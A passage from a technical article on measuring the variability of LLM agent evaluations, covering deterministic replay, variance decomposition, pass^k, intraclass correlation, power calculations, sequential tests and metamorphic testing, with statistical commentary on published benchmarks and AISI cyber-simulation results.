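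Editing a prompt makes a recording useless even sooner. If the developer adds a sentence to the refund agent's instructions, the agent's first request is already new, and the recording contains no response to it. A deterministic server and a seeded environment can still respond, because they compute their responses instead of looking them up. The developer then gets a new run that can be repeated.

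### Separating the grader from the agents

Stored trajectories also let a tester measure how much of the variation comes from the grader. The tester grades the same trajectories several times, and any change in the score must come from the grader. Repeating both the runs and the grading gives the total variation. If the two sources are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = variance from the runs + variance from the grader

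In the three repeats of *MM-ToolSandBox* described earlier, GPT-5.4's scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Regrading fixed trajectories gave a standard deviation of 0.95 points. Subtracting the grading variance from the total leaves 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56 for the runs, a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, so on these figures the grader varied more than the runs did.

The same calculation for Kimi 2.6 gives 0.70² − 0.79² = −0.13, and a variance can't be negative. Estimates from three repeats are too rough for this subtraction, so the result for GPT-5.4 is only a hint. A team that wants to know which source of variance to reduce needs more repeats of both kinds.

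In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a language model plays the user, so the agent can face a different conversation in each run. A second judge model checks whether the simulated user behaved coherently. To rely less on judges, the benchmark also compares the final state of the simulated apps with the expected changes. This check gives the same result whenever the final state is the same, but it doesn't measure whether the agent was polite or explained itself well.

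### What deterministic tests are good for

Replay is most useful when a failure is rare. Suppose a committee of agents makes a wrong decision in 5% of runs. To find the cause, a developer can replay a failed run up to a suspicious message, replace that message with one from a successful run, and let the agents continue on a deterministic server. If nothing else has changed, any difference in the outcome comes from the replacement. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai used the same logic when they altered a committee's internal state at a single token.

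Confirming a fix is harder without replay. Twenty successful runs after a change are weak evidence that it worked, because a system that still fails 5% of the time will pass 20 runs in a row about 36% of the time. Replaying the failed run tests the fix on the case that went wrong.

But this works only if the repair leaves the run unchanged up to the failure, as the new parser did. With a new prompt, the same seed can lead to different replies from the start. If the result is in effect a fresh run, even a useless edit will appear to fix the failure 95% of the time.

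To investigate a wrong payment, an auditor needs only a recording of the original run. If the server is deterministic and in its original configuration, the auditor can also recompute the models' replies and compare their hashes with the stored ones. A mismatch could mean that somebody altered the record.

### The case against a single fixed output

Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic inference for debugging and regression testing, but they object that a single fixed reply hides a model's range. They ran several experiments to support this objection.

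Their first experiment used 17 models and four classification tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The models answered each question in its original wording and in three kinds of altered wording. The researchers compared one greedy reply with a majority vote over ten replies sampled at a temperature of 0.7. They divided the average accuracy on the altered questions by the accuracy on the originals. For GPT-4o, this ratio was 0.87 to 0.93 with voting and 0.75 to 0.84 with greedy decoding. Voting also gave a higher ratio for most of the other models, with exceptions on individual tasks.

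In another experiment, models classified the sentiment and sarcasm of reviews and online comments. Sampling many replies and taking a vote improved on greedy decoding by at most about 5 to 18 points, depending on the model and task. One of the paper's figures for this experiment is labeled "Placeholder", so the size of the gains needs independent confirmation.

In a third experiment, models summarised news articles according to detailed instructions. The success rate of Mixtral-8x22B rose from 49% with one greedy summary to 68% with the best of eight sampled summaries. The researchers chose the best summary using the same scores that decided whether it succeeded, so an improvement was almost guaranteed, and a real user would not have those scores.

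In the last comparison, Joshi and colleagues looked for reasoning problems on which the greedy answer was wrong but at least one of several sampled answers was right. They interpret these as problems the model had the ability to solve. But one of their benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would produce at least one right answer in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. They did require the reasoning steps to be consistent with the answer, which would exclude some lucky guesses.

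All these experiments compare greedy decoding with many sampled replies. They support the claim that one greedy reply can be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it samples. They don't show that deterministic inference does harm, because none of them compares a deterministic server with an ordinary one.

A majority vote doesn't show what users will get either. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model gives the right answer in 60% of its sampled replies, but its greedy reply is wrong. A greedy test gives a success rate of 0%, and a majority vote over nine sampled replies is right 73% of the time, but a customer who receives one sampled reply gets the right answer 60% of the time. If 40% of the sampled replies were right, the vote would be right 27% of the time.

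Bjarnason and colleagues provide better evidence for the narrower claim, because they compared single runs of DeepSWE-preview at both temperature settings and the agent did much worse at temperature 0.

### Replaying many seeds

Deterministic inference doesn't require greedy decoding, because a fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable as well. A team can therefore test at the temperature its customers use and still repeat every run.

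Suppose the team runs its refund agents 200 times, with seeds 1 to 200, and 12 runs fail. The failure rate is 6%, and the replies vary no less than in ordinary sampling. If seed 137 produced one of the failures, the developer can rerun that seed and get the same messages, tool calls and wrong decision. This answers most of Joshi and colleagues' objection, since the team sees a range of outcomes and can examine each one.

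The program should derive a separate seed for each model call from the run's seed, the agent's name and that agent's call count. If all the agents drew from one series of random numbers, an extra call by the billing agent would shift the numbers for the other agents. With separate seeds, the shipping agent's random numbers stay the same, and its reply changes only if its own prompt does.

The 200 runs are a sample, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in any of them. The measured rate also applies only to the team's own server, and could be slightly different on another type of GPU or in another number format. If the team can reach a model only through a provider's API, this kind of sweep usually isn't possible, although the team can still record each run.

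A fixed schedule leaves out more, because all 200 runs deliver the messages in the same order and so test only one of the 34,650 possible orders. A failure that occurs only when the shipping agent answers first will never appear. The team can give the scheduler a seed too, so that each run has its own repeatable order. But if the billing agent nearly always answers first in practice, choosing all orders equally often would misstate the failure rate. The team would have to measure real delays and draw its schedules from those.

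Changing the seeds and the schedule also leaves the task's wording unchanged, and rewording alone often changed the decisions of the policy committees that Shimao and colleagues studied.

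## Statistical tests on repeated runs

The 6% failure rate from the 200 refund runs is an estimate, and another 200 runs with new seeds would probably give a slightly different figure. A tester therefore needs to know both the measured rate and how far it could be from the true one.

A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express the second quantity. The method used to calculate it produces a range that contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent runs, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of *p*. Here the standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200), or about 1.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.3%.

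This shortcut is inaccurate when there are few runs or few failures, and a statistics program can compute an exact interval instead. For the refund agents, the exact interval is about 3 to 10%. An agent that passes 19 of 20 runs has a measured pass rate of 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%.

### Why a benchmark score changes between repeats

Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks and the agent passes task *i* with probability *p_i*. A repeat of the benchmark means one run on every task. Each task adds 1 to the number of passes with probability *p_i* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

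*p_i*(1 − *p_i*)² + (1 − *p_i*)*p_i*² = *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)

If the tasks are independent of one another, their variances add up. The score is the number of passes divided by *N*, so its standard deviation between repeats is

*s* = √(Σ *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)) / *N*

A task that always passes or always fails adds nothing to *s*, the standard deviation of the average score across repeated runs. If an agent passes each of 500 tasks half the time, *s* is √125 / 500, or about 2.2 percentage points. If 200 tasks always pass, 200 always fail and the other 100 pass half the time, the average score is still 50%, but *s* falls to 1 point.

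Measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues fit this account. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of 500 coding problems on average. If every problem had the same chance of success, the standard deviation across runs would be 2.1 percentage points. They measured 1.5, so many problems must have been much easier or harder than average.

Even three runs allow a rough estimate of *s*, because every task contributes to it. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran web agents three times on 187 online-shopping tasks. The usual estimate of a task's variance is 1/3 when it passes in one or two of three runs, and 0 when all three results agree. A plain agent based on GPT-5.4-mini had mixed results on 35 tasks, so the task-by-task estimate of *s* is √(35/3) / 187, or about 1.8 points. The standard deviation of its three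 total scores was 0.9 points. For Gemini 3 Flash, the task-by-task estimate is 1.4 points and the reported standard deviation is 1.9. The task-by-task estimates are probably better, since a standard deviation from three totals is very imprecise.

They do assume that tasks are independent, and a slow server can break that assumption. Hajimiri and colleagues also tested agents that save lessons from one task for use in later ones, so an early mistake could affect much of the benchmark. Dependence between tasks usually makes the total score vary more than the formula predicts.

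### Uncertainty about the choice of tasks

The standard deviation *s* applies to a fixed set of tasks, so it is appropriate when a developer reruns the same suite after an edit. Predicting how the agent will do on customers' requests involves a further source of error, because a different set of test tasks would have given a different score.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population. Let *x_i* be the average score on task *i* over endless runs, and σ_i² the variance between runs of that task. With *K* runs per task, the variance of the overall score is

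(Var(*x*) + E[σ_i²] / *K*) / *N*

where E stands for the average over tasks. Var(*x*) measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and extra runs of the same tasks cannot reduce it.

In Miller's example, the pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between tasks, Var(*x*), is 1/12 and the average variance between runs of the same task is 1/6. Two runs per task reduce the total variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. Adding runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds, so a team that needs a larger reduction has to write new tasks.

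*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The first is performance on the given questions, and the second is performance on all questions of a similar kind. According to NIST's summary of the report, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also warns there that the common method of dividing the standard deviation of the results by √*N* makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. A developer who uses that method on a fixed suite could miss a real change.

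Standard errors also need to account for related tasks. On the reading test DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when he accounted for this grouping. Fifty refund tests that all use one customer's account are related in the same way. Ten runs on each of 20 tasks also don't count as 200 independent tasks.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce this uncertainty. For example, a model might answer a set of true/false questions correctly with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it always gets the questions with probabilities above one half right and the others wrong. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for a single run at temperature 1, but the tester can no longer reduce it by running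 each question several times. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, lowering the temperature to 0 would also raise the average score from 67% to 75%.

### Passing at least once and passing every time

Customers may care less about an agent's average success rate than about whether it works every time. The measure pass^k is the probability that all *k* independent runs on a task succeed, while pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k equals *p*^*k* and pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

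Testers don't know *p*, so they estimate both measures from *m* runs, of which *c* passed. The estimators count the ways of choosing *k* of the *m* runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Suppose an agent passes 8 of 10 runs. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three runs, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because any three runs include at least one pass. Cubing the measured 80% pass rate would give 51% for pass^3. This method gives estimates that are too high on average, because overestimates of the pass rate raise its cube more than equal underestimates lower it.

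For a whole benchmark, testers compute these values for each task and then average them. They can't calculate pass^k from the average pass rate. Suppose one agent passes each task 80% of the time, while another always passes 80% of the tasks and never passes the rest. Both average 80%, but pass^5 is 33% for the first agent and 80% for the second.

Real agents fall between these cases. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 on nano-agent solved 63.5% of the coding problems on average. If every problem had been equally hard, its pass^5 would have been about 10% (0.635^5), but it was 49.1%. Its pass@5 was 76.2%, so retries also helped much less than they would have with equally hard problems.

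The two kinds of measure can rank agents differently. In the shopping tests with Qwen 3.6-27B, an agent that stored workflows had an average success rate of 41.4%, compared with 39.8% for one that stored reasoning strategies. But the workflow agent passed all three runs on only 62 tasks, while the strategy agent did so on 64. Hajimiri and colleagues' figures are too close to establish which agent is more reliable.

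pass@k is useful when something can recognise a success, such as a program that tests each proposed code repair. A refund agent gets no such second chance after it has paid the wrong customer, so pass^k is more relevant there.

### Measuring consistency with intraclass correlation

Two agents with the same average can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, and the other may fail each task now and then. The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses this as a single number, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks:

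ICC = Var(*x*) / (Var(*x*) + E[σ_i²])

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if every task gives the same result in every run, and 0 if all tasks have the same pass probability. Miller's example, in which pass probabilities are evenly spread, has an ICC of 1/3. A rough calculation from the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues report gives an ICC of about 0.74 for Devstral-2 on nano-agent and 0.50 for DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym.

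Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for agent evaluations. They ran each sampled question 64 times and found that results on individual questions varied substantially. Besides random sampling, they list retry policies, time limits and outside services among the causes of variance within a question. Even with 64 runs, the 95% interval for an agent that passes a question half the time extends about 12 percentage points to either side.

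The ICC depends on the tasks as well as the agent. If an agent passes every task 99% of the time, its ICC is 0 even though it rarely fails. Adding tasks that it never passes would raise the ICC without making the agent more consistent. Testers should therefore report the ICC alongside the pass rate, and compare ICCs only when they come from the same tasks.

NIST's report obtains a similar split from a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. The models answered each table question more consistently, and their success varied more between table questions, so the table questions have the higher ICC. Zhang, Cai and Chen, in *Beyond the Singular*, likewise propose a layered model for benchmarks with several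 replies per prompt, because a single reply leaves random variation unmeasured.

### How many repeats a comparison needs

Suppose a developer benchmarks a system before and after an edit, and each version's score has a standard deviation of *s* between repeats. The mean of *n* repeats has variance *s*² / *n*. The difference between two such means has variance 2*s*² / *n*, because both means contain chance errors.

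If each version is run once and *s* = 1.5 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. An edit with no effect would then appear to gain at least 2 points about one time in six.

To limit false alarms to 5%, the developer ignores any difference smaller than 1.96 standard deviations. To detect a true difference *d* with 80% probability, called 80% power, *d* must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold. So

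*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2*s*² / *n*)

and therefore

*n* = 2*s*²(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

For *s* = 1.5 and *d* = 2, this gives 8.8, which rounds up to 9 repeats of each version. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the number to 35.3, or 36 repeats. Bjarnason and colleagues give the same numbers in their table of required repeats, part of which follows. The three columns use the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiments.

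| True difference | *s* = 0.7 points | *s* = 1.5 points | *s* = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The formula assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and that the developer already knows *s*. The first assumption looks reasonable, since 11 of the 12 sets of scores passed a check for normality, though with ten scores per set the check would detect only large departures. The second assumption matters more where the table gives very few repeats, because a developer cannot estimate *s* from one repeat. A developer with no earlier data therefore needs more repeats than the table gives, but only about one more where the table gives nine.

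Large effects need few repeats. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, gave coding agents an automatic diagnosis of each fault. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of solved problems rose from 48.5% to 70.9% across five agents. When they repeated the runs, the agents solved significantly more problems in every repeat with the diagnosis than in any repeat without it. Random variation is very unlikely to explain the 22-point gain. However, the diagnoses were derived from the benchmark's own tests, so the gain depends on having a test that reproduces the fault.

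The table covers only whether two versions differ on the same fixed tasks. To find out whether one is better on similar tasks in general, a developer also has to account for the choice of tasks. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores task by task, which removes much of the variation due to difficulty because both versions usually find the same tasks hard. If the two versions' average scores on each task have a correlation of 0.5, subtracting them halves the variance that comes from the choice of tasks.

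The number of tasks needed is then

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A² / *K* + σ_B² / *K*) / *d*²

where ω² is the variance of the true differences between tasks, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between runs for versions A and B. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no variation between runs, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 tasks. In another example with 198 tasks and a variance between runs of 1/6, going from one run per task to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

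On the same assumptions, a test of 500 tasks with nine runs each could detect a general difference of about 4.8 points, compared with 2 points for the fixed benchmark. A small edit would probably leave the two versions more alike than Miller's example assumes, which would bring the two figures closer together.

Official guidance has begun to recommend such planning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to use power analysis and to balance the number of tasks and runs against the budget. The network's members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. The guidance excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in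 January 2026 that covers agent systems and includes sections on running evaluations and analysing the results.

### Three completed attacks against six

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulation "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

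The success rate doubled, but with ten attempts per checkpoint, the confidence intervals are wide. The exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the second.

Fisher's exact test compares the two directly. It starts from the assumption that both checkpoints are equally capable, so that the nine successes fall at random among the 20 attempts. There are C(20, 9) = 167,960 ways to place them. In 62,120 of these, one checkpoint has at least six successes and the other at most three. The probability of a split at least this uneven is therefore

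62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Equally capable checkpoints would produce such a result more than a third of the time, so the counts do not establish an improvement. They don't establish equality either, because AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%.

AISI also found that the newer checkpoint completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first checkpoint had never completed it. Even if the first checkpoint had also made ten attempts and failed them all, Fisher's test would give a probability of about 0.21. Both results point toward improvement, but neither is strong evidence by itself. Comparing the number of steps completed in each attempt could be more informative than counting full successes. On "The Last Ones", the first checkpoint averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus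 4.6 averaged 16.

Ten attempts were still plenty to show that a model can complete the simulation, since a single completed attack proves it and the first checkpoint produced three. Measuring how often a model completes it takes far more runs.

AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. To calculate the uncertainty, it draws tasks at random from its results, then draws runs within those tasks, and repeats this 1,000 times. The spread of the estimates reflects both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. Only six of the tasks take human experts eight hours or more, so a different choice of long tasks could change the estimate considerably.

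### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A regression test for an agent can check a statement about many runs instead of one. Huo and colleagues call this a distributional assertion. They note that common test frameworks such as PyTest don't support such checks directly, and that developers often choose acceptable failure thresholds by judgement.

A simple test requires at least 18 passes in 20 runs. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% meets this requirement 92% of the time. But if an edit lowers the rate to 85%, the agent still meets it 40% of the time. More runs would distinguish the two rates more reliably, though many would be unnecessary for agents that are obviously good or bad.

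In a sequential test, the tester checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. For the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester first chooses an acceptable pass rate and an unacceptable one, here 95% and 85%. After each run, the tester updates the ratio of the probability of the results so far at a 95% pass rate to their probability at 85%.

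The ratio starts at 1. A pass multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, and a failure multiplies it by 0.05 / 0.15, or 1/3. To keep the rate of each kind of wrong decision to about 5%, the tester accepts the agent when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

The tester accepts the agent after 27 passes in a row, since 1.1176^27 is about 20. If the first three runs all fail, the ratio falls to 1/27 and the tester rejects the agent. The tester also rejects it if three failures occur anywhere in the first six runs. One failure cancels the evidence from about ten passes, so an agent that fails once needs 37 passes to be accepted.

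The test takes about 52 runs on average for an agent with a true rate of 95%, and about 38 for one at 85%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need about 90 runs. If the true rate is 90%, the test could return either verdict, because the tester has not declared that rate acceptable or unacceptable.

The tester has to choose the rates and thresholds before the first run. If the tester applies an ordinary 5% significance test after every few runs and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises above 5%, reaching about 14% with five equally spaced checks.

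Testing many tasks separately causes a similar problem. If each of the 200 tasks in a suite has its own test with a 5% false-alarm rate, about ten tasks will appear worse after a harmless edit. A team can compare the total score first, or use a stricter threshold for individual tasks and rerun the flagged ones with new seeds.

### When no run fails

For a rare and costly failure, such as paying the wrong customer, the hoped-for test result is no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *f*, the probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

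(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05

If all *n* runs pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 / *n*. The limit is about 1% after 300 clean runs, and lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. After 20 clean runs, the exact limit is about 14%. If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 470 runs with only that one failure to bring it back to 1%.

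With this bound, after 300 clean runs, a company that expects 10,000 refund requests can't rule out about 100 failures. If the true rate is one in 1,000, it should expect about ten, although its tests would probably have found none. To extrapolate to a lower rate, the company needs an additional assumption about how failures arise, because it can't distinguish one in 1,000 from one in a million using the clean runs alone.

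The runs must also be independent and resemble actual use. Repeating one prompt 300 times with the same seed on a deterministic server produces 300 identical runs, which count as a single observation. New seeds make the sampling independent but don't add new tasks. If the system fails only on refunds in a foreign currency, 300 runs on domestic orders won't reveal the failure.

The formula that converted debating agents into an equivalent number of independent voters also gives a rough count of independent runs. With *K* runs on each task, it becomes

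*n_eff* = *n* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × ICC)

Thirty tasks with ten runs each make 300 runs. If the ICC is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and if none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5% instead of 1%. The team can't estimate the ICC from a suite without failures, so it has to use an ICC from similar tasks or, more safely, run 300 different tasks once each.

A team also has to decide in advance which runs it may discard. Hajimiri and colleagues reran tasks after network problems and browser crashes, which makes sense when comparing methods. But a customer whose refund fails during a network problem has still experienced a failure. If the team chooses which failures to discard after looking at them, the 1% limit no longer applies.

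### Why tests of single agents don't give a system's pass rate

Testing each agent separately takes fewer resources than running the whole system, but multiplying the agents' pass rates may not give the system's pass rate. For three agents that each pass 95% of their tests, the product is 0.95³, or 86%.

As with the suite of 200 tests, multiplying the agents' success rates is valid only if their failures are independent. If all three agents must succeed, the system's success rate can be anywhere from 85%, when their failures never coincide, to 95%, when they always do. Independence is doubtful because agents based on the same model often make the same mistakes, as Batra and colleagues showed in their debate experiments.

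A bigger difficulty is that an agent's inputs in the system differ from those in its own tests. Suppose the billing agent writes a complete message in 90% of runs, and the refund agent decides correctly in 98% of tests with complete messages. The product is 88%. But the refund agent may notice that a date is missing and ask for it. If it recovers from half of the incomplete messages, the system succeeds in

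0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932

or 93% of runs. Now suppose that real billing messages are longer than the tidy examples in the tests, and the refund agent handles only 90% of the complete ones correctly. The success rate falls to 86%. The product can therefore be too high or too low, and the tests of single agents can't show which.

Huo and colleagues recommend testing complete tasks, from the user's request to the final result, because correctness depends on how agents, tools, memory and outside services work together. Testing complete tasks can also take fewer runs to set an upper limit on the rate of rare failures. Even if separate tests perfectly represented the agents' real inputs, 300 runs without failure for each of three agents would take 900 runs and set an upper limit of 1% on each agent's failure rate. Those limits add up to 3% for the system, whereas 300 runs of the whole system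 without failure give a limit of 1%. Separate tests remain useful for finding which agent caused a failure.

### What repeated runs cost

The main objection to repeated runs is the number of tokens they use. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 runs, or about 426,000 per run. At that rate, detecting a 2-point difference between two versions, with each version run nine times on each of 500 tasks, takes 9,000 runs and about 3.8 billion tokens. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36,000 runs and about 15 billion tokens.

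Many tests are far smaller. The plain shopping agent with Gemini 3 Flash used about 46,000 tokens per task, so 300 runs would take about 14 million tokens. AISI's attack simulations are much larger, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Forty attempts with each of two checkpoints could use 8 billion tokens, and 300 attempts could use 30 billion.

Token prices vary widely, but an assumed average of $1 per million gives a sense of scale:

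| Test | Tokens | Cost at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 runs of the shopping agent | 14 million | $14 |
| 2-point difference, coding benchmark | 3.8 billion | $3,800 |
| 40 attempts with each of two checkpoints | Up to 8 billion | $8,000 |
| 1-point difference, coding benchmark | 15 billion | $15,000 |
| 300 attack simulations | Up to 30 billion | $30,000 |

Cost is therefore a weak argument against 300 runs of a small agent, but a serious one when tasks are long or the differences to be detected are very small. A team may reasonably decide that a 1-point gain isn't worth detecting. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that the expense is a problem for academic groups. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

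A team can also save runs by repeating only the tasks whose results vary. Suppose 400 of 500 tasks always give the same result and the other 100 pass half the time. Nine full repeats take 4,500 runs. Running the 100 variable tasks nine times and the others once takes 1,300 runs and leaves the same variance between repeats. Each stable task still needs one run because an edit may break a task that used to pass every time. If a stable task's result changes, the team can run that task several more times.

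## Tests that vary the input on purpose

Rerunning one prompt with new seeds shows how much its results vary, but not whether a slightly different prompt would lead to another decision. If a refund system approves one wording of a request in all 300 runs, the confidence interval is narrow and close to 100%, even if the system always denies the same request when it is worded differently. More runs would only make the interval narrower. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai point out that exact replay has the same limitation, because it tests one starting state and none of the states close to it.

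### Checking a relation between answers

Once testers change the input, they may no longer know the right answer. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, checks a relation between answers instead. For a function that squares numbers, the results for 7 and −7 must be equal. If they differ, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing that the right answer is 49.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as

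*R_i*(*x_1*, …, *x_n*) ⟹ *R_o*(*f*(*x_1*), …, *f*(*x_n*))

Here *f* is the system, *R_i* is a relation between its inputs, and *R_o* is the relation that should then hold between its outputs. For a committee, *R_i* could be "both prompts list the same options, in different orders" and *R_o* "the committee chooses the same option". The test has to compare the options themselves rather than their letters, because "deny" may move from B to A.

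Some relations require the answer to change. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example of swapping two names in an asymmetrical relationship. If "Ann employs Bob" becomes "Bob employs Ann", the model should change its answer about who the employer is from Ann to Bob.

A relation can also reveal a poor plan when nobody knows the best one. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) makes an agent's goal stricter and checks that the new plan isn't shorter. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to fetch a cup but only 15 to fetch it and put it on the table. The 15-step plan also fetches the cup, so the 20-step plan was wasteful.

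With random sampling, two runs can differ even when the change in wording has no effect, so the tester has to compare approval rates over several seeds or use greedy decoding on a deterministic server.

### Checking a rule in every run

Property-based testing checks a rule, or property, that every run must obey. A program generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. For the refund agents, the rule could be that the payment tool never pays the same refund twice. The program would vary the orders, currencies and tool delays, then search each trajectory for two successful payments with the same refund number. Comparing only the amounts would cause a false alarm when a customer returns two identical shirts.

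A single violation proves that the fault exists, even if it occurs only once in 10,000 runs, and the tester doesn't need to know whether the refund was justified. But an agent that never pays anyone also obeys this rule, so the test needs a second one, such as that every approved refund leads to exactly one payment. ContractBench's check that agents use each download link before it expires works the same way.

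Tools such as Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, also search for a simpler input that still breaks the rule. With an agent, the simpler input may pass by chance, so the search needs deterministic inference or several runs per input.

### A design for a multi-agent system

The committee experiments by Shimao and colleagues, which used hand-checked rewordings, are a good model for a full test. One run per wording was enough because their server was deterministic and used greedy decoding, but a system that samples its replies needs several runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in outputs to repeated sampling.

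The team first lists the numbers, dates, options and constraints that each wording has to preserve, along with the question itself. Two people then check every variant against the list before the first run. If they checked afterwards, they might be tempted to discard the wordings that made the system look bad.

Next, the team runs every wording under several seeds, keeping the tool results and message order fixed. It should record refusals and crashes as separate outcomes. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) treats the spread between seeds as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers, because a model that always refuses would otherwise look perfectly stable.

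The following table uses invented data to show how many of five runs passed for each wording of four refund cases. Each case has its own four wordings, so the third wording of one case doesn't correspond to the third wording of another.

| Invented case | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged on arrival | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Returned one day late | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
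| Missing receipt | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Foreign currency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system can only approve or deny, its usual decision changes with the wording in one case out of four. As with the spread in scores, adding wordings can raise this share but never lower it, so a report should give the number of wordings tested. Metamorphic testing misses the error in the foreign-currency case because the system makes the same wrong decision every time.

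Chance can also change the usual decision. If the system decides a case correctly in 60% of runs, whatever the wording, and the team runs each of four wordings five times, there is a 77% chance that the majority decision will differ between at least two wordings. To see how much of the 25% could be due to chance, the team can run the original wording 20 times, divide the runs into four groups of five, and count how often the majority decision differs between groups.

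### More seeds or more wordings?

If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single result has three parts:

Var(*Y*) = σ²_task + σ²_wording + σ²_seed

The total variance consists of the variance between tasks, the average variance between wordings of the same task, and the average variance between runs of the same wording.

The tester estimates the seed part for a wording with pass rate *r* in five runs as 5/4 × *r*(1 − *r*). Four passes give 0.2 and three give 0.3, so the average for the missing-receipt case is 0.25. The other three cases give 0, so the average over all four is 0.0625.

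To estimate the wording part, the tester calculates the variance of the four pass rates in each case and averages it over the four cases, which gives 0.066. Some of this is seed noise, because each pass rate comes from only five runs. Subtracting that noise, 0.0625 / 5, leaves 0.053. The same method gives a task part of about 0.168. Tasks therefore account for 59% of the variance, wordings for 19% and seeds for 22%.

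For a fixed set of *N* tasks, with *W* wordings per task and *S* seeds per wording, the variance of the average score is

σ²_wording / (*N* × *W*) + σ²_seed / (*N* × *W* × *S*)

The invented test has a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. Another 80 runs could double either the number of seeds per wording or the number of wordings. Doubling the seeds would lower the standard error to 6.1 points, while doubling the wordings would lower it to 4.5. Adding wordings helps more, even though seeds account for slightly more of the variance in a single run, because each new wording also comes with new random draws.

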